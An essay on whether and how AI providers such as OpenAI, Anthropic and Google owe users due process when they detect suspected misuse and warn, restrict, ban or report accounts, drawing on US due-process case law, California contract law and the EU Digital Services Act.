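# Due process when AI providers enforce usage policies against suspected misuse

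## How AI providers detect misuse and act against accounts

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) each publish a usage policy that forbids some uses of their AI models, such as building weapons or running scams. The policy is part of the user's contract with the company. The companies also watch for violations, mostly with software, and when they suspect one they can warn the user, restrict or close the account, or pass the user's details to the police.

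Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted attempts to use Claude for hacking, surveillance, fraud, weapons development and biological misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found, so they show how serious misuse can be but are little evidence of how common it is. A user wrongly suspected of misuse can lose a paid subscription, months of saved work or, for a business, the software its product runs on. Due process, the usual safeguard against punishing the wrong person, means notice of the accusation, a chance to answer it, an impartial decision-maker and reasons for the decision, before the penalty or soon after it.

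### What the policies forbid, and whom they bind

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the version in force since 20 November, prohibits terrorism and child sexual abuse material in the same list as academic dishonesty, real-money gambling, political campaigning and safety testing that OpenAI did not request. OpenAI also bars customers from using its models' output to train a rival model. It gives a safety reason, that the copy may gain the abilities without the safeguards, but the rule plainly protects its business too. A violation of the usage policy can therefore range from plotting a bombing to having an essay ghostwritten.

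Whether a request violates policy can also depend on which account sends it, because providers make exceptions. OpenAI grants them to particular partners case by case. Anthropic tailors its restrictions for some government customers, and runs verification programmes through which security researchers and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds anyone who submits input to its products. That includes people chatting on Claude.ai, businesses that connect their own software to Claude through the programming interface (API), companies that buy access through a cloud provider or reseller, and the customers of all these businesses. Those customers, such as someone asking a shop's chatbot about a refund, may not know that Anthropic's rules apply to them. A business that puts a chatbot in front of the public must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but Anthropic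 does not require the business to name Claude or Anthropic.

Under an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the business customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its end users do. Anthropic applies a similar rule to agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools such as a web browser. Whoever builds or deploys an agent must make sure that its actions comply.

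### One case, from flag to appeal

Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber spends several evenings asking when a former employer's office empties, how its security guards divide their shifts, and what a knife wound does. He may be planning an attack or writing a crime novel. OpenAI explains how it handles such conversations in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

Software screens conversations first. OpenAI uses reasoning models, blocklists and classifiers, which are models that sort text, images or accounts into categories such as "likely violation". OpenAI acknowledges that some risks only show up as a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. A question about closing times, for example, would not suggest misuse on its own.

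Anthropic works in much the same way. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can run at once, each looking for one type of harm. To monitor possible hacking and Claude's use of computers, Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together. This can expose an operation whose separate steps all look innocent. Its investigators also look for odd spikes in account activity and read the forums where criminals trade methods.

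Providers use a different technique, hash-matching, to detect child abuse images. The provider computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. In the first half of 2026, this produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Hash-matching finds only images that somebody has already catalogued. A classifier for new material produced another 2,018 reports.

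OpenAI takes reports from users as well. They can't help much here, since the subscriber is the only person in the conversation.

The software produces a flag, an automated signal that an account or conversation may break the policy. The provider can then hold back a reply while it runs another check, and the subscriber may notice the delay. OpenAI uses such checks for some biology and cybersecurity requests, and it tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that seeing a notice about the check does not by itself mean they broke the rules. Anthropic makes the same point about blocked replies in its policy.

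A person may then review the flagged conversation. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that trained staff assess it in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation, send the case up for closer review, or dismiss it. A novelist has his best chance of having the case dismissed at this stage, if the rest of his messages concern plot and character. But six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Transparency & content moderation* only that its team "may review" flagged content. Google also uses "may" for its API customers in *Additional usage policies*, and says its employees can confirm or correct the software's classification. It is best to assume that human review happens often, but no provider promises it in every case.

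If the reviewers decide that a user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to revoke the user's access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. Most such cases involve only OpenAI and the user, but if the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police, which is called referral.

OpenAI "may notify" users of what has happened, with details and reasons, but does not commit to doing so. Google makes a firmer commitment in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, under which users "will receive" a notification, in the product or by email, once the company has confirmed a violation.

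On 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users complained online that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning, including subscribers paying $200 a month. The Chinese business news site 每经网 covered the complaints in *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) ("ChatGPT suddenly bans accounts en masse, paying users included"). Some users said they had lost access to chat histories and work files. OpenAI's support account directed them to the appeal link in the ban email, or to a form if they had received no email, but did not explain the bans. The complaints are users' own descriptions of what happened, and some of the bans may have been correct, but users who don't know why they were banned have little to say in an appeal.

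All three companies accept appeals, which their own staff decide. Anthropic also lets banned users log in to export their data, but it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation.

### When the suspect is a business's customer

The sequence changes when the suspicious request arrives through the API. The provider has a contract with the business and often cannot tell which of the business's customers sent the request. *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI sorts requests by risk for GPT-5 and later models. If an organisation repeatedly crosses a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. In principle, one customer's repeated requests could disable a product that thousands of others use.

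To avoid this, a business can label each request with a "safety identifier", a stable code that stands for one end user without revealing a name. OpenAI can then block only that person. This arrangement helps the business more than the end user, because OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A mistaken block therefore appears to be permanent, at least for that identifier, while a business that loses access has an account and a support contact.

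The rules are more lenient for suspected hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the loss of access is temporary, and human review and warnings come first if the business supplies identifiers. Anyone who needs access back within the seven-day period can contact support. OpenAI also acknowledges in the document that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

Anthropic measures violations across a customer's whole API account when it issues warnings, and lets the business decide whether to pass on user IDs. Google has four possible steps for Gemini API customers, starting with an email to understand what the customer is doing and how to bring it within the rules. The other three are limits, suspension and closure. On Google's main cloud service, staff may also ask the business for clarification. Google's *Abuse monitoring* exempts customers with invoiced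 billing accounts from having their prompts logged for abuse monitoring.

### The range of actions

A provider has many options short of a ban, and some take effect before anyone has decided that the user did wrong. *Cyber Safety* explains that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking skills, it rerouted suspicious requests to a weaker model. OpenAI made the switch visible in request logs and began adding notices to the product. Anthropic can steer Claude's reply away from harm by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions that the model receives before the user's message. Its description of this step doesn't mention telling the user. In *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic adds that it may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to repeat violators, and admits that its detection produces false positives, which are innocent uses treated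 as violations.

| Action | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed reply | Holds the answer while it runs a further check | OpenAI |
| Blocked reply | Withholds the answer | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Steered reply | Adds instructions that change how the model responds | Anthropic |
| Weaker model | Sends the request to a less capable model | OpenAI |
| Stricter filters | Raises the sensitivity of detection for one user, temporarily | Anthropic |
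| Warning | Tells the user of a suspected violation | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Limit on sharing | Stops the user from sharing content, or hides a custom chatbot from the public store | OpenAI |
| Usage limit | Slows or caps use of the service | Anthropic, Google |
| Suspension | Removes access for a time | Google, OpenAI |
| Block on an end user | Refuses requests from one customer of a business | OpenAI |
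| Ban | Removes access with no end date, sometimes across several accounts or services | OpenAI, Google |
| Referral | Passes information to the police or another outside body | OpenAI, Anthropic |

Users do not always face the measures in the table in order. OpenAI weighs the severity of the violation, any earlier violations and legal requirements, and it can go straight to a ban. A referral can accompany a ban or any other measure. Penalties in the same row can also differ in scope. A Google ban for serious violations may cover the customer's other Google services as well as Gemini, including, for many people, their email.

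### Misuse and the other grounds for a ban

Many bans have nothing to do with misuse of the model. OpenAI also deactivates accounts for improperly sharing logins or API keys, getting around access restrictions, or failing to complete an age or identity check. Users in Italy have 60 days to finish the age check before OpenAI disables the account. OpenAI may also suspend an account that a stranger seems to have broken into. Anthropic bans accounts created from countries it does not serve, and in April 2026 its help pages also listed use by under-18s as a reason for a ban, as Business Today noted in *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

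These grounds require different proof, and users can answer them in different ways. A user who fails an age check can prove their age with a document. Whether someone created an account in an unsupported country is a question of fact, even if the evidence is sometimes poor. Deciding whether a user misused the service usually requires judging what they meant, so a fair hearing matters most in these cases.

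The grounds for acting against an account can also overlap. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that the banned accounts also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The deception is misuse, and disguising a location can be a separate problem.

Published totals lump all this together. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules on supported regions, with no breakdown. The August 2025 version of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* mentioned only the usage policy beside the ban count. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic began counting more kinds of ban or just described the same count more fully.

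Even a total for the usage policy alone would not isolate misuse, because Anthropic's policy also forbids stolen payment cards, unauthorised resale and access from unsupported regions. Anthropic's financial disclosures also combine misuse with other violations. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Enforcement therefore puts a lot of revenue at risk, but the figure does not show how many of those customers were dangerous and how many were, for example, reselling access.

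### How this differs from social media moderation

Most experience with this kind of enforcement comes from social media, where a moderator typically judges what a user has published. Other people can see the post, report it and argue about whether it should have been removed. Usually, nobody else sees a user's conversation with a chatbot. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT interactions are "uniquely private". The provider therefore has to rely on its own monitoring, and outsiders have almost no way to check its decisions unless the user discloses the conversation.

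AI providers also check text that their own models wrote. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* states that the company's systems look for violations in outputs as well as prompts, so a user could in principle come under suspicion for a passage that the model added unprompted. A social network, by contrast, rarely helps write the posts it removes. An AI provider can also refuse to produce harmful text, but the user may still have broken the rules by asking for it. Google's examples of misuse include "attempting to generate" several kinds of forbidden content.

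An AI provider cannot recall an answer that a user has already copied from a private conversation, so it penalizes misuse by restricting future access. A wrongly banned user loses the tool for everything, including the many uses that nobody questioned. A social network, by contrast, can delete one post and leave the account active, and it can restore the post if it made a mistake.

The two kinds of service overlap in places. OpenAI runs a public store for custom chatbots, lets users share content and hosts forums, all of which it moderates much as a social network would. European law makes a similar distinction. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online services when they moderate content, applies to only some features of Claude.ai, and the EU's reporting templates do not always suit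 a service like Claude.

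## What due process means

Procedural due process concerns how an authority decides to penalise someone. A banned user is complaining about due process if they say that nobody told them the charge or listened to their answer, but not if they say that the rule is too strict.

The term "due process" comes from law that binds governments. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". American judges have spent decades working out what this requires when officials stop a welfare payment, suspend a pupil or discipline a police officer. Their reasoning is useful for any institution that punishes people on suspicion, though whether a private AI company owes its users anything similar is a separate question.

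### The parts of a fair procedure

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) contains an unusually full list of what a fair hearing needs. New York City residents had sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments or were about to. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed the matter with the recipient. If the caseworker and a supervisor still wanted to end the payments, the city sent a letter with its reasons and gave the recipient seven days to ask a more senior official for a review. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not meet them. Recipients could get a full hearing before an independent officer only after their payments had stopped.

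The Court accepted the notice but objected that recipients could not speak to the person deciding their case or question the witnesses against them. Most could not write well enough to defend themselves on paper, and the caseworker was poorly suited to present their side, having gathered the evidence against them. The city therefore had to offer recipients a hearing, to which they could bring a lawyer, before it cut off their benefits.

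The same parts apply to a suspended AI account. Suppose the ChatGPT subscriber who asked about knife wounds and security guards' shifts really is writing a crime novel. Notice means telling him which conversations led to the suspension and which rule they seem to break. He then needs a chance to answer, perhaps by sending the chapter, and an impartial person to read it. Under *Goldberg*, an official with some earlier involvement in a case could still decide it, unless he had taken part in the decision under review. The reviewer should rely only on the rules and on evidence the novelist has had a chance to rebut, so a secret tip from a neighbour should not count against him.

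Reasons let him check that the reviewer did this. A few sentences are enough if they name the evidence that mattered. Finally, review lets someone else correct a mistake. Because New York already provided a full hearing later, the Court allowed the earlier one to be simple, with no complete record or formal findings.

When one part of due process is missing, the others can fail too, as happened in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997). A Pennsylvania university had suspended one of its police officers, Richard Homar, after his arrest in a drug raid. His managers met him to hear his side but did not tell him that the state police had reported an alleged confession, so he could not respond to it. Five days later they demoted him to groundskeeper because of that report. He got his chance to respond only the day after the demotion letter, when he had read the police report and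 met the university's president, who upheld the demotion.

### Good rules, good service and accuracy

*From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a paper on online reporting systems, distinguishes procedural justice from substantive justice, which concerns whether outcomes are fair. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, for example, and a student may think the company should not regulate essays. Even a perfect hearing would not address her objection, because it would only establish whether she broke the rule. A company could also have an excellent rule against bioweapons but enforce it unfairly, by deciding cases at random.

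Due process also differs from good customer service. A support agent may restore an account within the hour out of goodwill, without finding out whether the user did anything wrong. That helps the user, but someone else with the same facts and a less generous agent may stay banned. In November 2026, OpenAI's support account helped banned ChatGPT users by pointing them to an appeal form, but they still didn't know what accusation they had to answer.

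Even if a company's software is very accurate, users it wrongly flags need a hearing to show that it made a mistake. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case on school suspensions, the U.S. Supreme Court majority said that worries about procedure would be "mostly academic" if discipline never went wrong, but nobody claimed that it never did. Moderation practitioners in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) likewise said that full accuracy is impossible at scale, which is why they wanted appeals. How often AI providers make mistakes has to be measured.

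### Two reasons to value procedure

The more obvious reason is that accused people often know things that their accusers don't. Dwight Lopez, one of the pupils in *Goss*, was suspended from a high school in Columbus, Ohio, after a disturbance in the lunchroom damaged school property in 1971. By his account, the school suspended at least 75 other pupils the same day, and he was only a bystander. Nobody told him why the principal thought otherwise, or asked for his side. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a school must tell a pupil facing up to ten days' suspension what the charge is and, if he denies it, explain the evidence and let him give his version. This could happen minutes after the incident. The Court recognised that 75 hearings would be a considerable burden, but did not accept that this excused the school from holding them.

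This reason is weaker when the accused has little to add. In *Gilbert*, the university argued that state rules required it to suspend any employee charged with a felony. If so, the Court said, the only question at a hearing would have been whether the charge existed.

The other reason for due process is respect. New Public's *Social media punishment does not need to be a Kafkaesque nightmare* quotes a TikTok user who rarely posted or commented, was banned, and received only a form reply naming a youth safety policy. The user felt "guilty of some secret crime I wasn't allowed to know about". Even if the ban was correct, the user was treated poorly. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* lists impartiality, neutrality and respect for individual rights among the principles that people value whatever the outcome of a case.

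The two reasons lead to different conclusions when nothing the user says could change the result. A hearing would then prevent no errors, but the user still deserves an explanation. Explaining a decision takes far less work than holding a hearing, so it seems right for the provider to explain even then, unless doing so would create a danger.

Psychologists have also studied whether fair treatment makes people more likely to follow rules. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering. Among residents who had dealt with the police or courts, believing the procedure was fair strengthened this view of legitimacy more than a favourable result did. Tyler had to rely on people's own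 accounts of their lawbreaking.

Social media companies can observe rule-breaking directly. In *Social media governance* (2021), Tyler, Katsaros, Meares and Venkatesh concluded from two studies on Facebook, conducted with the company's permission, that procedures users rate as just can reduce repeat violations. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues took the same approach to Twitter in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (2022), surveying 10,487 rule violators.

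Users' ratings of a procedure are weak evidence of whether it is fair. A user who knows he is guilty may rate the process as fairer, and may have been less likely to reoffend anyway. A company could also improve its ratings with a gentler message while banning the same people. One practitioner in *Content Moderation Futures* said that work on how well moderation functions is often unrelated to work on how people perceive it.

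Users sometimes respond better to a bot than to a human. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit, involving 9.3 million users, and compared what users did after hearing from a bot, an individual moderator or a shared moderator-team account. Users were most likely to keep posting without further trouble after a message from a bot, and most likely to cut back sharply after one from a team account. This was not an experiment, so bots may have handled the easier cases, and a Reddit user with a removed post has far less at stake than someone who loses an account. The study also found that elaborate explanations reduce resistance in routine cases but can backfire after serious violations. Providers should still explain serious bans, because a user needs the explanation to contest a mistake.

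### How much procedure a case needs

The hearing in *Goldberg* was expensive, and the Court soon declined to require it in every case. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints, a worker named Eldridge was receiving disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. He disagreed in writing, but the agency stood by its view and his benefits stopped. He sued, arguing that he should have had a *Goldberg* hearing before they stopped.

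The Court decided the case by weighing three factors:

1. The private interest: what the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far extra or different safeguards would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so a worker who wrongly loses them is less likely to become destitute than a welfare recipient, though the Court admitted that this difference can be overstated. Written medical reports settle most disability cases, so oral testimony from the worker would add little, and Eldridge could already see his whole file and reply to it. Hearings before payments stopped would cost money, partly because almost everyone would ask for one if the payments continued in the meantime.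 Eldridge could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, but such cases took more than a year to resolve.

The three factors have no set weights, and reasonable people can apply them differently. Two lower courts had sided with Eldridge, and two justices dissented. The reversal rate on review was 58.6% or 3.3%, depending on what the parties counted. The *Mathews* Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first official had misjudged the evidence available at the time. Similarly, if a novelist first produced his manuscript on appeal, a reversal would not prove that the first reviewer had misjudged the original evidence.

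The cost of due process deserves real weight. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing and could rarely recover the money. The majority in *Mathews* added that deserving claimants may end up bearing the cost, because welfare budgets are limited. Procedures also tend to accumulate. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how US regulators took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number in an air quality standard. That was a general rule rather than a decision about one person, but a company that adds a check after every scandal could end up with an appeals process that nobody can follow.

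Spending five minutes reviewing each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would take 950,000 hours, or about 900 people working full time for those six months. Hearing only the users who ask would take much less time, since many spammers and resellers would presumably never ask. But if asking kept the account open, every spammer would have a reason to ask. A provider can avoid this by restricting the account while it considers what the user says.

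### When a hearing after the penalty is enough

The university suspended Homar, the police officer, without a hearing, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that he was not entitled to one beforehand. The university had good reason to take an officer facing a felony charge off duty. His loss was temporary, and fairly small if a hearing followed promptly. The state police, an independent body, had also arrested and charged him, so the university was not the only source of the suspicion.

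Those conditions can lapse. The criminal charges against Homar were dropped on 1 September 1992, but the university did not meet with him until 18 September. The Court said that the risk of error had risen substantially once the charges were dropped, and it sent the question of delay back to the lower court.

Dismissal requires more process than suspension. *Gilbert* recounts the Court's earlier holding that a public employee with job security must have at least a brief hearing before being dismissed. A suspended employee can still argue for reinstatement, but after a dismissal it may be too late to change the employer's mind. By the same logic, an AI provider with good grounds can suspend an account first and hear from the user afterwards, but it should hear from the user before making a ban permanent.

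The later hearing must also be able to repair the damage. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), a Nebraska prisoner lost property because staff had failed to follow the prison's own procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a claim for compensation afterwards was enough because it could have covered his whole loss. An AI provider can refund a wrongly banned user's subscription but can't undo a deadline the user missed because of the ban. And when its software bans someone by mistake in the ordinary course of enforcement, the company could have planned for that mistake.

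### Three invented cases

Suppose a pharmacology student keeps her notes and essay drafts in a chatbot account. Nine days before a deadline, she asks which common drugs are lethal in small doses and hard to detect, because her assignment is on forensic toxicology, and the software flags her. If the provider bans her, she would lose a term's work, and a successful appeal three weeks later would come too late for the deadline. A reviewer who saw only her messages could easily misjudge her, but the assignment sheet would probably settle the matter in minutes. The provider can refuse further questions about poisons while it waits for her reply, so asking her first adds little danger. She should therefore get notice and a chance to answer before any ban. As in *Goss*, an informal exchange is enough, and she doesn't need a lawyer. If the provider does suspend her first, it should let her download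 her drafts the same day.

Suspending an account affects more people when it is shared. Suppose 300 employees of an accountancy firm share one company account, and one of them asks for 20 emails that imitate a bank. He may be committing fraud or preparing a test of whether his colleagues fall for scams. Suspending the firm would punish 299 people whom nobody suspects. The provider may not know who sent the requests, but the firm can find out and produce any paperwork for the test. Blocking one user would contain most of the danger in the meantime. The provider should show the firm the requests and allow a few days before any wider suspension, much as OpenAI usually does for businesses that use its API.

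A firm can defend itself well in writing, unlike many of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. But it may be quick to blame the employee to save its account, just as the caseworker was a poor advocate for the recipient, so the employee needs his own notice and chance to answer. The case for advance warning is much weaker if the firm itself looks like a front for fraud, since its owners could use the time to move their operation elsewhere.

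Suppose a user spends three days asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen, how to spread it through the air, and when a particular railway station is busiest. The provider should suspend him immediately. He might be a screenwriter, but even if nine in ten such users were harmless, the tenth could kill thousands of people, and advance notice would give him time to save the answers and open an account with another provider. The majority in *Goldberg* accepted that officials may act before a hearing when the public is in danger, as when they seize food unfit to eat. The Court in *Goss* allowed schools to remove dangerous pupils before a hearing, but still required one as soon as practicable.

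Unlike in Homar's case, no independent body has confirmed the suspicion against this user, which comes from the provider's own software. A second reviewer, preferably one who knows some biology, should therefore examine the conversations within hours, and the user should be able to answer within days. The provider may have good reasons to conceal how it detected him, but it can still tell him the dates and subject of the conversations. This reveals little, because he wrote the questions himself. If he turns out to be a screenwriter, the provider can restore his account and clear his record, but it could not undo a report to the police as easily.

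## Does a private AI company owe its users due process?

New York City had to give welfare recipients a hearing because the Constitution binds governments. A company that bans a novelist is ending a contract with a customer, which businesses do every day without a hearing. The argument that AI companies owe their users more than this has four premises: losing an account can do serious harm; users cannot easily switch or bargain; the company writes the rules, applies them and judges disputes about them; and this kind of power should come with procedural duties.

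### The argument and its weak points

The harm from a ban depends on what the user kept in the account. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes loses very little, while the pharmacology student would lose a term's notes. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may delete a banned user's data and refuse a refund. It refunds the unused part of a subscription bought on its website if it ends the subscription for a reason other than a violation, so a user wrongly found in violation loses money as well as access. Anthropic also limits its total liability to six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, set a similar limit based on 12 months' payments. A user who loses a $5,000 commission along with the account would bear almost all of that loss.

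Probably only a minority of banned users depend on their AI provider the way a household depends on a water company it can't change. A banned ChatGPT user can open a Gemini account within minutes, and for casual users that seems to be an adequate replacement. But the new account won't have the old conversations, and a business that built its product around one model has to adapt and retest it on another while its customers wait. A Google ban can also take away the user's email. The complaints about OpenAI's bans in November 2026 don't show how common such losses are.

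Hardly any users could have negotiated better terms. OpenAI tells users who dislike a change in its terms to stop using the service, and Anthropic treats continued use as acceptance. The companies can answer that users agreed to the terms voluntarily. That is a fair answer to a student who knew that OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty and had ChatGPT write her essay anyway, but a poor one to someone suspected of misuse who had followed the rules. Choosing the other company would not have given that person a much fairer procedure, because OpenAI may ban users if "we determine" that they broke the rules, and Anthropic may do so if "we believe" they did.

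OpenAI gives users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK better terms than other users of the same product. Its *Europe Terms of Use* require it to act "reasonably and objectively" when it decides that a user broke the rules. Before closing an account, it must make reasonable efforts to warn the user, who can then export their data. It can skip the warning if the law forbids one, if continued access would cause damage or if a warning would be inappropriate. The last exception is broad. European users can also sue in their local courts, while most disputes with users elsewhere go to arbitration. The most likely explanation for the better terms is that European consumer law is stricter.

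Even in Europe, OpenAI writes the rules, builds the software that detects violations and employs the people who decide appeals. The legal scholar Joan Barata also pointed out in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that AI chat services implement some of their content policies at the technical level instead of writing them as rules.

Someone also has to decide how a general policy applies to unusual cases. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) studied language models that classify material using only an official policy. The models tended to misjudge exceptions and to flag harmless posts that mentioned minority groups. Adding detailed rules learned from the models' mistakes cut false positive rates for these groups by up to 24.1 percentage points. The study tested hate speech and consumer contracts, so the figures may not carry over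 to chatbot misuse. But an AI company faces the same problem with novelists and security testers, whose legitimate work can resemble misuse, and users may never see the detailed rules it adopts.

Companies have a good reason to enforce their policies themselves, since an outside judge would be too slow to stop a dangerous user. But the need for speed is a weaker reason for the company to make the final decision three weeks after a suspension. Anthropic also has the right to end access without notice for any violation, including reselling access, not just in emergencies.

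A company that judges its own bans also has a stronger incentive to stop misuse than to avoid wrongful bans. If it wrongly bans one subscriber, it loses one subscription, while a missed attack could kill people and bring lawsuits. Lost revenue still gives it some reason to be careful, especially with large business customers.

The final premise, that such power should carry procedural duties, is the easiest to reject. Governments owe people hearings partly because they can imprison them, and because most people can't easily move to another country. AI companies have no comparable power over their users, and making them justify their choice of customers restricts their freedom. Procedure is also expensive, and dishonest users can exploit it, for example by appealing only to learn how the company caught them.

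EU legislators tried to limit these costs when they wrote the DSA. The law doesn't require companies to give reasons to people who spread deceptive commercial content in bulk. It also exempts most small firms from the additional duties of online platforms. If someone keeps filing plainly baseless complaints, a platform must warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. OpenAI similarly forbids its European users to abuse its appeals process.

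The argument therefore supports duties that increase with what the user could lose, much as *Mathews* requires of governments. Almost any banned user except a bulk spammer could reasonably expect a short explanation and a review of the decision. Whether a court would enforce these duties depends largely on where the user lives.

### American law

Under the state action doctrine, the constitutional guarantee of due process binds governments and only rarely private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company in Pennsylvania had cut off Catherine Jackson's power over unpaid bills, and she argued that it owed her notice and a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, even though the state regulated the company heavily and Jackson said it had a monopoly. A banned chatbot user who can choose among several other providers has an even weaker claim.

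The doctrine has exceptions. The Constitution can bind a private company that performs a function traditionally reserved to government, such as running an election, or that acts jointly with officials or is compelled by them. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), which concerned a public-access television network, the Court held that hosting other people's speech is not such a function. A banned user would have a better case if officials had forced the company to impose the ban.

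Most American users therefore have to rely on their contract. In these terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law, which implies a promise of good faith in every contract. That should rule out a ban the company knows is baseless. But courts are reluctant to use the implied promise to override a right that the contract expressly grants. It is also hard to prove that a company didn't "believe" there was a violation, because the company holds most of the evidence.

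California courts require fair procedure from some powerful private organisations. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (2000), an insurer had removed an obstetrician from its list of preferred doctors without a hearing. Their contract let either side end the arrangement without cause, but the California Supreme Court held that he was still entitled to fair procedure if the insurer was so powerful that removal would significantly impair an ordinary doctor's ability to practise. An ordinary chatbot subscriber would struggle to meet this test. A small software company whose whole product depends on one AI model would have a better argument, but a court would have to extend the doctrine a long way to accept it.

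Platforms that ban users also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that restrict objectionable material in good faith. When Meghan Murphy sued Twitter for banning her over posts about transgender people, a California appeals court held in 2021 that Section 230 blocked her claims, including breach of contract. But in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court let users pursue contract claims over Meta's alleged promise to act against scam advertisements.

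It is uncertain how far Section 230 protects AI services. A prompt is information the user provided, so a ban over prompts resembles Murphy's. An answer from ChatGPT is harder to call someone else's information, because OpenAI's own model wrote it. If OpenAI banned a user over a passage the model added unprompted, Section 230 might offer the company little protection. The user would still have to show that the ban broke the contract.

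A state could require AI companies to explain their enforcement decisions, but the law might conflict with the companies' right to free speech. Florida and Texas passed laws requiring large social media platforms to explain their moderation decisions. One federal appeals court blocked Florida's requirement as too burdensome, while another upheld the Texas law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether such requirements are constitutional.

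### The layers of the Digital Services Act

European law gives users more specific rights, but these depend on how the law classifies the part of the product they were using. The DSA covers only intermediary services, which broadly means services that transmit, store or search for information from other people. Some of its duties apply to all of these services, while others apply only to certain types.

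| Layer | Main procedural duty | Where it may apply to AI products |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediary services (Article 14) | Publish the rules and enforce them fairly | Web search in a chatbot |
| Hosting services (Article 17) | Give users reasons for a restriction | Public custom chatbots; saved private chats are disputed |
| Online platforms (Articles 20 and 21) | Offer an internal appeal and access to an out-of-court dispute body | Public custom chatbots and forums |
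| The largest platforms and search engines | Assess risks to society and undergo annual independent audits | ChatGPT, or at least its search function |

Article 14 comes closest to a general duty of fairness. According to the Council of the European Union's text, companies must enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Their terms must also describe how they use algorithms and human review in moderation. Article 12 requires the same companies to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, but neither article requires a hearing.

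The statement of reasons under Article 17 is more useful to a banned user, but only hosting services have to provide one. A hosting service stores information that users provide and ask it to store. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT does this with prompts, because users expect to reopen and continue old conversations and so implicitly ask OpenAI to store what they write. They also report the opposing view of Hacker and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that users of such models request information more than they provide it, and that the model writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the prompt, at least, comes from the user.

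Lorente and Gardhouse have the better argument for saved chats, which users plainly want OpenAI to keep. Their argument is weaker for temporary chats, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days even though the user chose not to save them. Article 17 also covers only restrictions based on information the user provided. It would cover a ban over a prompt about poisons if the chat counts as hosted, but not a ban for failing an age check. It is unclear whether it would cover a ban over the model's output.

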